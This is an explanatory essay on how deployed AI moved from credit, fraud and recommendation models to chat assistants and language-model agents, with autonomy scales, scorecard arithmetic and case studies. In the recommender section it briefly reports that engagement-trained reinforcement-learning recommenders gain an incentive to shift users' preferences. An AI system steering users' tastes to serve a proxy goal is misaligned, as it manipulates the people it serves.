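# From predictive AI to language-model agents: how deployed AI changed and what it means for risk

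## What are predictive, reactive and agentic AI systems?

Predictive, reactive and agentic systems are three kinds of AI that came into wide use one after another. A predictive system turns data about a case into a score or a ranking. A reactive system uses a language model to turn a prompt into an answer, and an agentic system works towards a goal by taking steps in other software. Until about 2020 most deployed AI was predictive. Lenders used it to estimate whether a borrower would repay, card companies to flag suspicious payments, and streaming services to pick what to show subscribers next. Chat assistants built on language models followed, and then products that browse, buy, edit files and run programs. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, divide the field in much the same way. They add that most deployed language models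 still stop after each response, and the user or the surrounding software determines what happens next.

Predictive AI is a model trained for one task. It returns a score, a class (fraud or not fraud) or a ranking. An institution chooses the cut-off score that triggers a decision, and a rule or an employee carries out that decision.

A reactive language-model system answers a prompt and then stops until the next one. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. Such a program is called a foundation model because developers train it once on broad data and other people then adapt it to many tasks, often just by giving it written instructions.

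An agentic system, or agent, runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, ordinary software carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. Each request the model makes for a step, such as a search, a database query or a payment, is a tool call. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop, stores the memory and enforces the permissions. Words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the same caution in its survey of thirty agent products.

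| | Predictive AI | Reactive language-model system | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Data about one case, usually in fixed fields | A prompt in ordinary language, perhaps with documents | A goal, then the result of each step |
| What comes out | A score, class or ranking | Text, code or an image | Actions through tools, usually with some text |
| Who decides the next step | The institution, through a cut-off, or an employee | The person who reads the answer | The language model, within its permissions |
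| What it remembers between uses | Nothing new until developers retrain it | The conversation, sometimes notes on the user | The state of the task, often a longer-term store |
| When a person reviews the result | Before the decision in doubtful cases, otherwise in later checks | Before acting on the answer | At set approval points, or after the action |

A disputed card payment shows how the three kinds of system differ. A customer reports a charge of 180 dollars from a shop she has never heard of. The bank's fraud model, a predictive system, uses the amount, place, time and her past spending to produce a score of 0.83. That is above the bank's cut-off of 0.80, so the claim goes to an investigator, who decides whether to refund her. A chat assistant, which is reactive, explains the dispute procedure and drafts a letter, but nothing happens to the money until she or a bank employee sends the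 letter. An agent with access to the bank's systems looks up the transaction, compares the claim with the refund policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. If the refund is a mistake, the money has moved before anyone at the bank has reviewed the claim. The agent may also have used the fraud model as one of its tools, so the three kinds can be combined.

### Where the labels come from

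Credit scoring and fraud detection systems were in use for decades before the name "predictive AI" caught on. Practitioners spoke of scoring, statistical models or machine learning. No other kind of AI was in wide commercial use, so they didn't need a name to distinguish this one. "Predictive AI" is a retronym, like "acoustic guitar". People adopted it to distinguish these systems from generative AI, which produces text and images.

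"Reactive" also has an older meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the word "agent" in computer science to the 1970s and finds no standard definition today. In the literature it surveys, a reactive agent has no internal picture of its surroundings and acts only on rules that link a condition to an immediate response. Researchers contrasted it with a deliberative agent, which reasons over a symbolic model of the world, and many eventually argued for hybrids of the two. A chat assistant is reactive only in that it waits for a prompt and stops after answering. It doesn't fit the older meaning because it can work through a long argument before it answers.

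Companies that sell agents don't agree on what the word means either. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to do tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model once might finish a job without help and so meet OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's, because the script directs the process.

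Company leaders have done much to popularize describing this history in waves. In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, described three waves to *MIT Technology Review*. According to Thubron's *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI*, the first was classification, in which deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) sorted images, audio and other input into types. The second was generative, and the third would be "interactive", with machines carrying out multi-step tasks by talking to other machines and to people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a four-part version in his keynote at the CES trade show in January 2025: perception AI, generative AI, agentic AI and physical AI (robots and vehicles).

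These forecasts come from people with a stake in them. Nvidia sells the chips that such systems run on, and Suleyman said in the same interview, as DW quoted him, that he had long bet on conversation. The sequence may still be right, and products roughly like those Suleyman described did follow. But describing the changes as waves suggests that each kind of AI replaces the last, and neither version establishes that.

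Recent surveys divide the stages differently. Abuadbba and colleagues count five: rule-based automation, classic machine learning, deep learning, generative assistants, and agentic and multi-agent AI. Their list starts well before Suleyman's. This matters for banking because a history that starts with deep learning leaves out credit scores computed from a few dozen well-chosen fields, which belong to classic machine learning or plain statistics. Abuadbba and colleagues also trace security incident response software through the later stages. At first, the software only flags anomalies. A generative assistant then drafts a summary or suggests a query, which a person still has to run. An agent opens the ticket, queries the logs and triggers the repair.

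Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a history in which all three stages are kinds of agent. The first, symbolic agents, followed hand-written rules and formal logic. The second, reinforcement-learning agents, learned how to act in a particular environment by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The third, agents built on language models, are new in that one pretrained model can direct the system through tasks for which it wasn't specifically trained. These histories differ partly because they classify different things. Suleyman classifies products by their output, Abuadbba and colleagues classify automation by technique, and Arunkumar and colleagues classify agents by what controls them.

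### Four cases that don't fit neatly

Recommenders are the hardest systems to place in a sequence from predictive to reactive to agentic AI. A recommender is predictive in that it uses data about a user to produce a ranking. But the ranking is also an action, because it determines what the user sees without an employee checking it first. The user's response then feeds the next ranking. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning into their live products. Developers can train such a system to raise engagement over weeks rather than to predict the next click, and research cited in the paper shows that this gives it an incentive to shift users' preferences, since some changes in taste make users easier to keep. (The paper also says that reinforcement-learning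 systems making open-ended decisions over long periods had not yet been widely deployed to the public, which seems somewhat at odds with those examples.) A recommender of this kind has a goal and acts directly and repeatedly, but it lacks the breadth of a language-model agent, and nobody can give it a new task in a sentence.

A trading program that places orders raises a similar problem, with higher stakes per action. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could use the same forecasting model. The first program is predictive AI because it only displays the model's output, while the second acts on that output without a person in between. The second is still not an agentic system by the definitions above, because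 no language model chooses the steps. But I would not rely much on that distinction when deciding how closely someone should watch the program.

A chatbot with web search makes tool calls, so it is more than a bare language model. Staufer and colleagues still distinguish it from browser agents because it mostly retrieves and summarises, whereas a browser agent can run in the background, start when an event triggers it, and complete transactions. To meet their inclusion criteria, a product must be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and have write access, meaning that it can change things as well as read them. By these criteria, a chatbot that looks something up, answers and waits is still reactive. But the same product may offer a "deep research" mode that plans and runs a long series of searches unaided,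 so a user can switch from a reactive system to an agentic one within a single application.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Some later definitions were stricter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote one from 1997 that requires an agent to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Systems that met this definition existed long before language models were connected to payment tools. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Chan and colleagues note that Google was using reinforcement learning to control the cooling of data centres at about the same time. These examples count against the statement by Abuadbba and colleagues that deep-learning systems could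 predict but not plan or act. The statement is a fair description of most of what firms bought in those years, but not of what laboratories had built or of everything in operation.

The three-stage account describes the order in which AI systems were widely deployed, not the order in which they were invented. Ordinary businesses got scores and rankings first, then general-purpose chat assistants, then language-model agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 products they examined had come out, or gained major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. The stages also overlap, since an agent can call a fraud score, a chat assistant can become an agent for a single request, and a recommender has features from both ends of the table.

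### Autonomy as a matter of degree

If these categories overlap, a scale may work better. Engineers have long used scales of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale.

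Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but set no threshold where agency begins. The four are underspecification (the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (how far its actions take effect without a person in between), goal-directedness, and long-term planning. In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the references and writes the text, while a more agentic system takes the topic, finds the material and compiles the review itself. On this view, the recommender above scores high on directness and goal-directedness and rather low on underspecification, which is more useful to know than whether it is an agent.

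Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and what kind of environment it is), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels of driving automation. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it works) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. Autonomy alone therefore doesn't distinguish AlphaGo from a tool-using language model, but the two differ in efficacy and generality. AlphaGo has the lowest efficacy of the four systems and can only play Go.

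The efficacy scale lacks a category for the environments where software agents work. It sorts environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones that a system can influence only through human intermediaries, and physical ones with tangible objects. A stock exchange order or a refund fits none of these, because it has a real effect without a human intermediary or a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify Claude's environment as primarily mediated, with some more direct influence through calls to other software. That was reasonable in early 2025, but agents now ordinarily act through such calls, and the classification treats them as an exception.

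The scale that later work has taken up most readily comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. Applied to the refund agent, with a bank employee as the user, the levels come out like this:

- **L1, operator.** The employee runs the dispute and calls on the agent for single pieces of work, such as a summary of the transaction history.
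- **L2, collaborator.** The two share out a plan, and the employee can take over any part of it.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the employee's judgement, for instance on whether the customer's account is credible. The employee can pause it or ask for changes but cannot take the controls.
- **L4, approver.** The agent comes back only when something blocks it or when an action needs a sign-off, perhaps any refund above 500 dollars.
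- **L5, observer.** The employee can read the logs and has an emergency off-switch.

The model and the tools can stay the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the system is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency grows with the tools available. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Chan and colleagues make a related point about factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product in front of them.

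Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy level independently of its capability, but their proposed test also measures capability. They suggest running the agent on test tasks with no help, then adding more and more user involvement until it passes some threshold of success. An agent that passes without help counts as L5, but whether it can do so depends largely on its capability.

When Staufer and colleagues placed their thirty products on this scale, most covered a range. Chat-first assistants sat between L1 and L3 in ordinary use, although a deep research mode could reach L5. Browser agents ran at L4 to L5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person configures the agent at L1 or L2, but once deployed it often runs at L3 to L5, started by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present. It therefore makes more sense to assess the autonomy of a particular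 deployment, with its particular permissions, than that of a product as a whole.

The same level number can also mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. Staufer and colleagues require at least "intermediate" autonomy, which is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and treat it as equivalent to L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A bank and its supplier could therefore agree on "level 3" but have different degrees of autonomy in mind because they are using different scales.

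Another difficulty is deciding who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or machine. If the customer talks to the refund agent directly, she is the user, and an L4 agent that asks for approval before paying her 180 dollars may be asking her to approve her own refund. The level describes only how involved the user is, so someone has to specify the bank's own oversight separately.

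*ARC* adopts the five levels and holds that higher ones need stricter governance. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but risk does not rise evenly from level to level. Feng and colleagues themselves judge that an L5 agent that can earn money unaided poses similar risks to an L4 agent that needs only one simple approval to do so. They also warn that approvers who lose interest start to approve requests without checking them. An employee who clicks "approve" on two hundred refunds a day is closer to an observer than the system's L4 label suggests.

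## How did credit scores, fraud detectors and recommenders work, and where did they fail?

Credit scores, fraud detectors and recommenders all use records of past cases to assess new ones. Many of their failures occur because the decision affects what the institution can observe afterwards. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### Credit scoring

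The first commercial credit scores were sums that a shop clerk could do by hand. Academic histories usually start with a 1941 report by David Durand for the National Bureau of Economic Research, but Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, finds it unclear whether that report influenced anyone in the trade. She attributes the spread of scoring in the United States largely to Fair, Isaac & Company, which the operations researchers William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty top US consumer lenders to explain the idea of scoring applicants, and one, American Investment, replied. Fair, Isaac had installed its first scorecards there by 1958, and by 1960 it had a system for the lender's 800 operations nationwide.

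The product was a printed card that listed questions and the points for each answer. A clerk asked the applicant each question, wrote down the points, added them up and compared the total with a cut-off that management had chosen. The designers used only addition because they couldn't rely on clerks in small-town shops to multiply.

Making a scorecard took a lot of manual work. Fair, Isaac's analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres, photographed customer files and shipped the film to California, where women working from home at piece rates turned the handwriting into numerical codes. The analysts needed two snapshots from each file, one from the time of the application and one from later, to link what the lender knew at the start to how the loan turned out. They also had to define a "bad" borrower. Depending on the lender's policy, this could mean one missed payment, two in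 a year, or three months without paying at all. The outcome a credit score predicts has therefore always been partly a matter of definition.

Modern scorecards usually get their points from logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds rather than probabilities. If 2% of borrowers of a certain kind default, 98 repay for every 2 who don't, so the odds of repayment are 49 to 1. Logistic regression assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a sum:

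ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of late payments in the past year, and each b is a weight. Software searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Because the formula is a sum, each fact can add its own number of points regardless of the others, so a clerk can work out the score from a printed card.

Log-odds are awkward to read, so developers convert them to a friendlier scale:

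score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Lenders set the two constants, the factor and the offset, by convention. Suppose a lender wants 20 extra points to double the odds of repayment, and 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to their logarithm, so the factor is 20 ÷ 0.693, or 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or 501.9. A borrower with a 2% risk of default has odds of 49 to 1 and scores 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 49, which is about 614.

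| Risk of default | Odds of repayment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 565 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 587 |
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 614 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 634 |

If a late payment halves the odds that a borrower will repay, it lowers any borrower's score by 20 points. But the same 20-point drop adds more risk when the score is already low. A borrower who drops from 634 to 614 goes from a 1% risk of default to 2%, while one who drops from 585 to 565 goes from about 5% to 10%.

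The lender has to choose a cut-off separately from the formula, based on what each kind of mistake costs. If a loan that goes well earns 100 dollars and a default loses 2,000, the lender needs at least twenty good loans to cover each bad one. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a score of about 588, so a lender interested only in profit would approve applicants above that. A lender using the same model but with cheaper funding or a better way of recovering debts would set a lower cut-off and approve people the first lender refuses.

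Fair, Isaac at first insisted on building a separate model for each lender, because a model of one population couldn't be trusted for another. A person therefore had a different credit risk at each firm that scored her. This changed when the company began building scorecards from credit bureau files, which contain repayment records from many lenders. FICO, as the company is now called, dates its general-purpose score to 1989 and its arrival at all three major US bureaus to 1991. The bureaus kept different data, so each needed its own model, but Fair, Isaac scaled the results so that a given number meant the same level of risk at all three. In Poon's view, these changes made risk look like a property of the person, where before it had plainly been a comparison between an applicant and one lender's past customers.

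The score then spread to the mortgage market, which it wasn't designed for. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, describes how Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company in the US mortgage market, adopted the FICO score in 1995 to screen borrowers more consistently. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's helped spread it to mortgage finance outside the government-sponsored system. Lenders had mostly used credit checks to approve or refuse borrowers. With a graded score, they could offer different terms at each level of risk, including to people they would previously have turned away. Poon argues that the subprime mortgage market was built on this change. She explains how subprime loans became easy to value and resell, but doesn't show that the scores were wrong or that they caused the defaults that began in late 2006.

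#### What a lender doesn't see

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose loan officers refused almost everyone who had recently changed jobs, except for a few people they knew well, who then repaid. A model trained on those records will treat a recent job change as harmless, which may be quite wrong for the strangers who apply next. If the model instead underrates a group of applicants, the error lasts longer, because the lender keeps refusing them and never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake.

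Statisticians have methods for guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, and credit bureau files may show whether some of them repaid other lenders. But the direct test is to lend to a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and accept the losses, which few lenders want to do.

Credit scores for applicants with thin files, meaning few accounts or a short history, rely on little information, so they can be right on average and still be far off for many individuals. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that the random error in US credit scores has a standard deviation about twice as large for minority consumers as for others. In its model, this difference causes roughly half of the estimated disparities between the groups in access to credit and in how well credit is allocated.

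Noise in a credit score matters a lot near a lender's cut-off. In a made-up example, two applicants would both score 614 if the bureau knew everything about them, and the lender's cut-off is 588. One has a thick credit file, and the error in her score has a standard deviation of 13 points. The cut-off is two standard deviations below her true score, so if errors are normally distributed, she has about a 2.3% chance of being refused by mistake. The other has a thin file and a standard deviation of 26 points, which raises the chance to about 16%. Doubling the noise therefore makes a mistaken refusal about seven times as likely. Noisier scores also lead lenders to approve more applicants who can't afford the loan and who damage their records further when they default.

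*How Costly is Noise?* traces the difference mainly to the credit reports rather than the scoring algorithms, which suggests that lenders can't fix it just by buying better software. People with little credit history may also get less credit and so never build more history. Some information is missing from credit reports because lenders choose not to report it. Payday lenders, for example, typically don't tell the credit bureaus when a borrower pays off a loan, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports, so these loans can lower a borrower's score but are unlikely to raise it.

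#### Do better models help everyone equally?

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tested what happens when lenders replace older statistics with machine learning. They compared each US mortgage borrower's predicted risk of default under a traditional logistic regression and under a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Switching to the random forest was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian borrowers.

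A more accurate model helps some borrowers and hurts others because it separates people whom a cruder model lumps together. Two borrowers who both had a predicted risk of 2% might be reassessed at 1% and 3%. If one group has more members whose predicted risk rises, that group loses on average, even if the new predictions are more accurate for every group. Fuster and colleagues call this effect flexibility and distinguish it from triangulation, in which a flexible model reconstructs a characteristic it wasn't given, such as race, from other data. They attribute most of the gain in accuracy to flexibility, so regulators would do little to prevent these losses by banning the use of race.

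The consequences also differ between mortgage pricing and mortgage approval. In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists report that the unequal effects are strong in the interest rates offered to borrowers who get a mortgage, but that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get a mortgage in the first place. An overall judgment of whether the newer model is fairer would have to weigh these two results against each other.

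#### The Apple Card complaint

The best-known public dispute over a credit algorithm began in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. An Apple co-founder reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Customer service staff couldn't explain the limits, and cardholders had to wait six months to ask for an increase. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the waiting period.

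The state regulator investigated and cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), its statisticians ran regressions on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also account for its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The regulator did fault the bank and Apple for poor customer service and for a lack of transparency. (Federal law required lenders to explain refusals, but not the size of a limit.)

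The finding is strong evidence that the bank did not treat otherwise identical men and women differently. But the comparison holds credit histories constant, and those histories still reflect older discrimination. If a couple followed custom and put the mortgage in the husband's name, a model that doesn't use sex as an input will still rate him more highly. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledges that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality." The complainants were right that the couples had been treated unequally, but the cause was probably not an unlawful rule in Goldman's software.

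### Fraud detection

Fraud models have to catch thieves who have every reason to outwit them, while most borrowers don't try to trick a credit model. In the early 1990s, counterfeiters were getting past the physical security features on payment cards, according to *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014), an industry insider's recollection. HNC Software, a San Diego company, responded in 1992 with Falcon, a program that checked card transactions in real time. HNC had helped develop the underlying technology for the US Defense Department. *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud*, in the Los Angeles Times, compares the technology to the methods "smart" weapons use to find targets, and puts annual losses from card theft and counterfeiting at the time at about $1.5 billion.

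Falcon builds a spending profile for each cardholder and measures how far a new payment departs from it. A $400 electronics purchase at midnight might be ordinary for one customer and very odd for another. A neural network computes the score by passing the data through layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them, which lets it respond to combinations. On a simple scorecard, a foreign purchase and a large purchase each change the score by a fixed number of points, but a network can treat the two together as far more suspicious than those points would suggest. However, people can't read the reasons for a score directly from the network, as they can from a scorecard. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes an add-on called the Reason Reporter, which gave investigators a list of reasons with each score.

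Banks reported large improvements early on. Mellon Bank, which used a rival network from a company called Nestor, said in American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* that its investigators were catching four frauds a day, 28 times the previous rate, and that it expected its 1993 losses to fall by 40%. Colonial National Bank credited Falcon with cutting losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the post by as much as half. These are the banks' own figures, but even if they are somewhat inflated, a 28-fold rise in the detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

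#### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a good fraud detector's alerts are usually wrong, because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments will flag 800 frauds and 4,995 honest payments. Only about 14% of its 5,795 alerts are correct.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. This detector classifies 99.5% of payments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud. A score of 0.83, like the one the bank's model gave the disputed payment described earlier, can be read as an 83% chance of fraud only if the developers have checked the model's scores against how often fraud occurs in the payments the bank handles.

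Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more fraud. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest payments but catches 60% of frauds. The bank now gets 600 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 38% of alerts are correct, but it misses 400 frauds instead of 200. Which setting is better depends on what an alert leads to. The looser setting's six false alarms for each fraud may be acceptable if the customer gets a text message asking whether she made the purchase, but would not be if each alert led to a fine.

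Fraud detectors also become less accurate as thieves adapt. Once thieves notice that large purchases get cards blocked, they can test a card with a small purchase or stay close to the owner's usual habits, and a model trained on last year's thefts will miss them. Vendors respond by retraining on data pooled from many banks, so thefts at one bank can help train the model that protects the others. FICO's *Fraud Prevention* reports that more than 10,000 institutions contribute data and more than 4 billion cards are covered. But the correct labels often arrive late, because some cardholders notice a theft only when they read their statement. A bank that blocks a payment also has the lender's problem with refused applicants, because it doesn't find out whether it was right unless the customer confirms or denies the purchase.

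#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that flagging people as suspicious can have serious consequences. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims, to select benefit claims for officials to check. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials who received a high-risk case got no information on why it had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had already concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

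The harm to families came from rules and officials as much as from the model. For years the authorities and courts read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who failed to document a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also classed many parents as fraudsters on weak evidence and denied them payment plans. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

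How much the algorithm is to blame is debatable. Some of the harshest investigations began with suspicions about particular childcare agencies, after which officials pursued the agencies' customers as a group, so there would have been a scandal even without the model. But the model directed more of the checks at people on low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship, and each check exposed a family to penalties far too severe for a paperwork error. The official who reviewed each case was supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but couldn't do so properly without knowing why the model had flagged it.

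### Recommendation

The best-known recommendation method from the 2000s became famous largely through a contest. In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, only about 1% of the cells would have contained a rating, and the task was to predict the rest.

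Matrix factorisation does this by giving each customer and each film a short list of numbers. One of a film's numbers might turn out to track how serious it is, and the customer's matching number how much she likes serious films, although nobody labels the numbers in advance. The predicted rating is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the film, an adjustment for the customer, and a score for how well the two lists match. Say the average rating is 3.6 stars, the film usually gets 0.4 more than that, and the customer tends to give 0.2 less. Her list is (1.2, −0.5) and the film's is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the lists term by term and adding the results gives a match score of 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66. The prediction is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.66, or about 4.5 stars. Training adjusts all the numbers until the predictions come close to the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers to reduce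 fitting to quirks in the data.

The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with a blend of many models. Netflix never deployed the whole blend. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, and that the company had by then moved to streaming, where it could observe what people watched. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, including a form of matrix factorisation.

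YouTube went further in shifting from ratings to behaviour. Covington, Adams and Sargin described its two-stage system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). One neural network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and another ranks them by how long the user is expected to watch. They chose to predict watch time because ranking by the chance of a click rewards misleading titles, since a user who clicks and leaves after ten seconds counts the same as one who stays to the end.

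Like a scorecard, the ranking network ends in a logistic regression. It is trained on clicks, with each clicked example weighted by the minutes watched. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 5 minutes on average. An ordinary logistic regression would learn odds of 20 to 980. With the weighting, the odds become 100 to 980, or 0.102, close to the true average of 0.1 minutes watched per showing. The odds can therefore be used to predict watch time, as long as clicks are rare.

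#### Optimising a stand-in

Watch time is a better proxy for satisfaction than clicks, but an imperfect one. People sit through videos they regret, and they stop watching a useful repair video once the tap is fixed. A system that ranks by a proxy favours whatever scores well on it, including items that don't serve the real aim. If longer viewing brings a larger audience, video makers also adapt by keeping viewers waiting for the answer.

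The recommender's choices then shape the data it learns from. A video that nobody sees gets no watch time, so the system has no evidence that anyone would have liked it and keeps ranking it low. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse, but a recommender's cycle takes hours instead of years. Platforms can gather evidence by showing some items at random, though some of those recommendations will be dull. Changes in the users themselves are harder to correct for. If someone watches more of a subject because the system kept offering it, their viewing record doesn't show whether they already liked the subject or came to like it through the recommendations.

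#### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers have tried to measure these effects by randomly assigning people to different social media feeds. In the largest early test, around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

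The comparison group in that experiment did not see Meta's usual feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the same period. If those measures made the algorithmic feed milder, the experiment would understate the difference.

Later studies of Twitter, now X, have been less reassuring. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), asked users to judge posts chosen by the platform's algorithm and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, which is direct evidence that engagement and satisfaction can diverge. The study measured reactions to posts, not lasting changes in opinion.

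*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) measured how feed ranking affects political attitudes. During the 2024 US campaign, volunteers installed a browser extension that moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in their X feeds for ten days. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer with fewer such posts and colder with more. The extension let the researchers run the experiment without X's help.

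*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues. Users who switched the other way did not become less conservative on those issues. One explanation in the study is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they turned it off. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties.

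These results conflict less than they seem to. Removing the algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes in 2020 or in 2023, as one would expect if its influence persists through the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect by turning the algorithm on, and Piccardi and colleagues found one by changing one kind of content while leaving the rest of the ranking in place. The studies still disagree about hostility between parties, which shifted in ten days in one study but not in seven weeks or three months in the others. The platforms, years and interventions all differed, so nobody yet knows which difference was responsible. None of the experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because the participants were still reading posts by people who wrote for the algorithm.

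### The case against deciding about people by prediction

Some researchers think that using machine learning to predict people's futures, and then making decisions about them based on those predictions, is flawed in ways that better models won't fix. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) examines such systems, including tools for pre-trial detention, child protection and hiring. It argues that they share shortcomings serious enough to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy one.

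Several of the shortcomings appear in the cases above. What a developer can measure, such as watch time, differs from what matters, such as satisfaction. Accuracy differs between groups, people change their behaviour once they know the measure, and a model trained on one population is used on another. Those affected often can't contest the result, as Dutch parents found. Wang and colleagues also argue that some life outcomes are hard to predict, however much data one has.

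Their most distinctive objection is that a good prediction isn't enough to decide what to do. A lender that estimates a high risk of default may charge more interest, but the higher payments make default more likely, and the borrower might have managed at the lower rate. To choose well, the lender would need to know how the terms it offers affect the risk, which a model that predicts default from past loans doesn't estimate.

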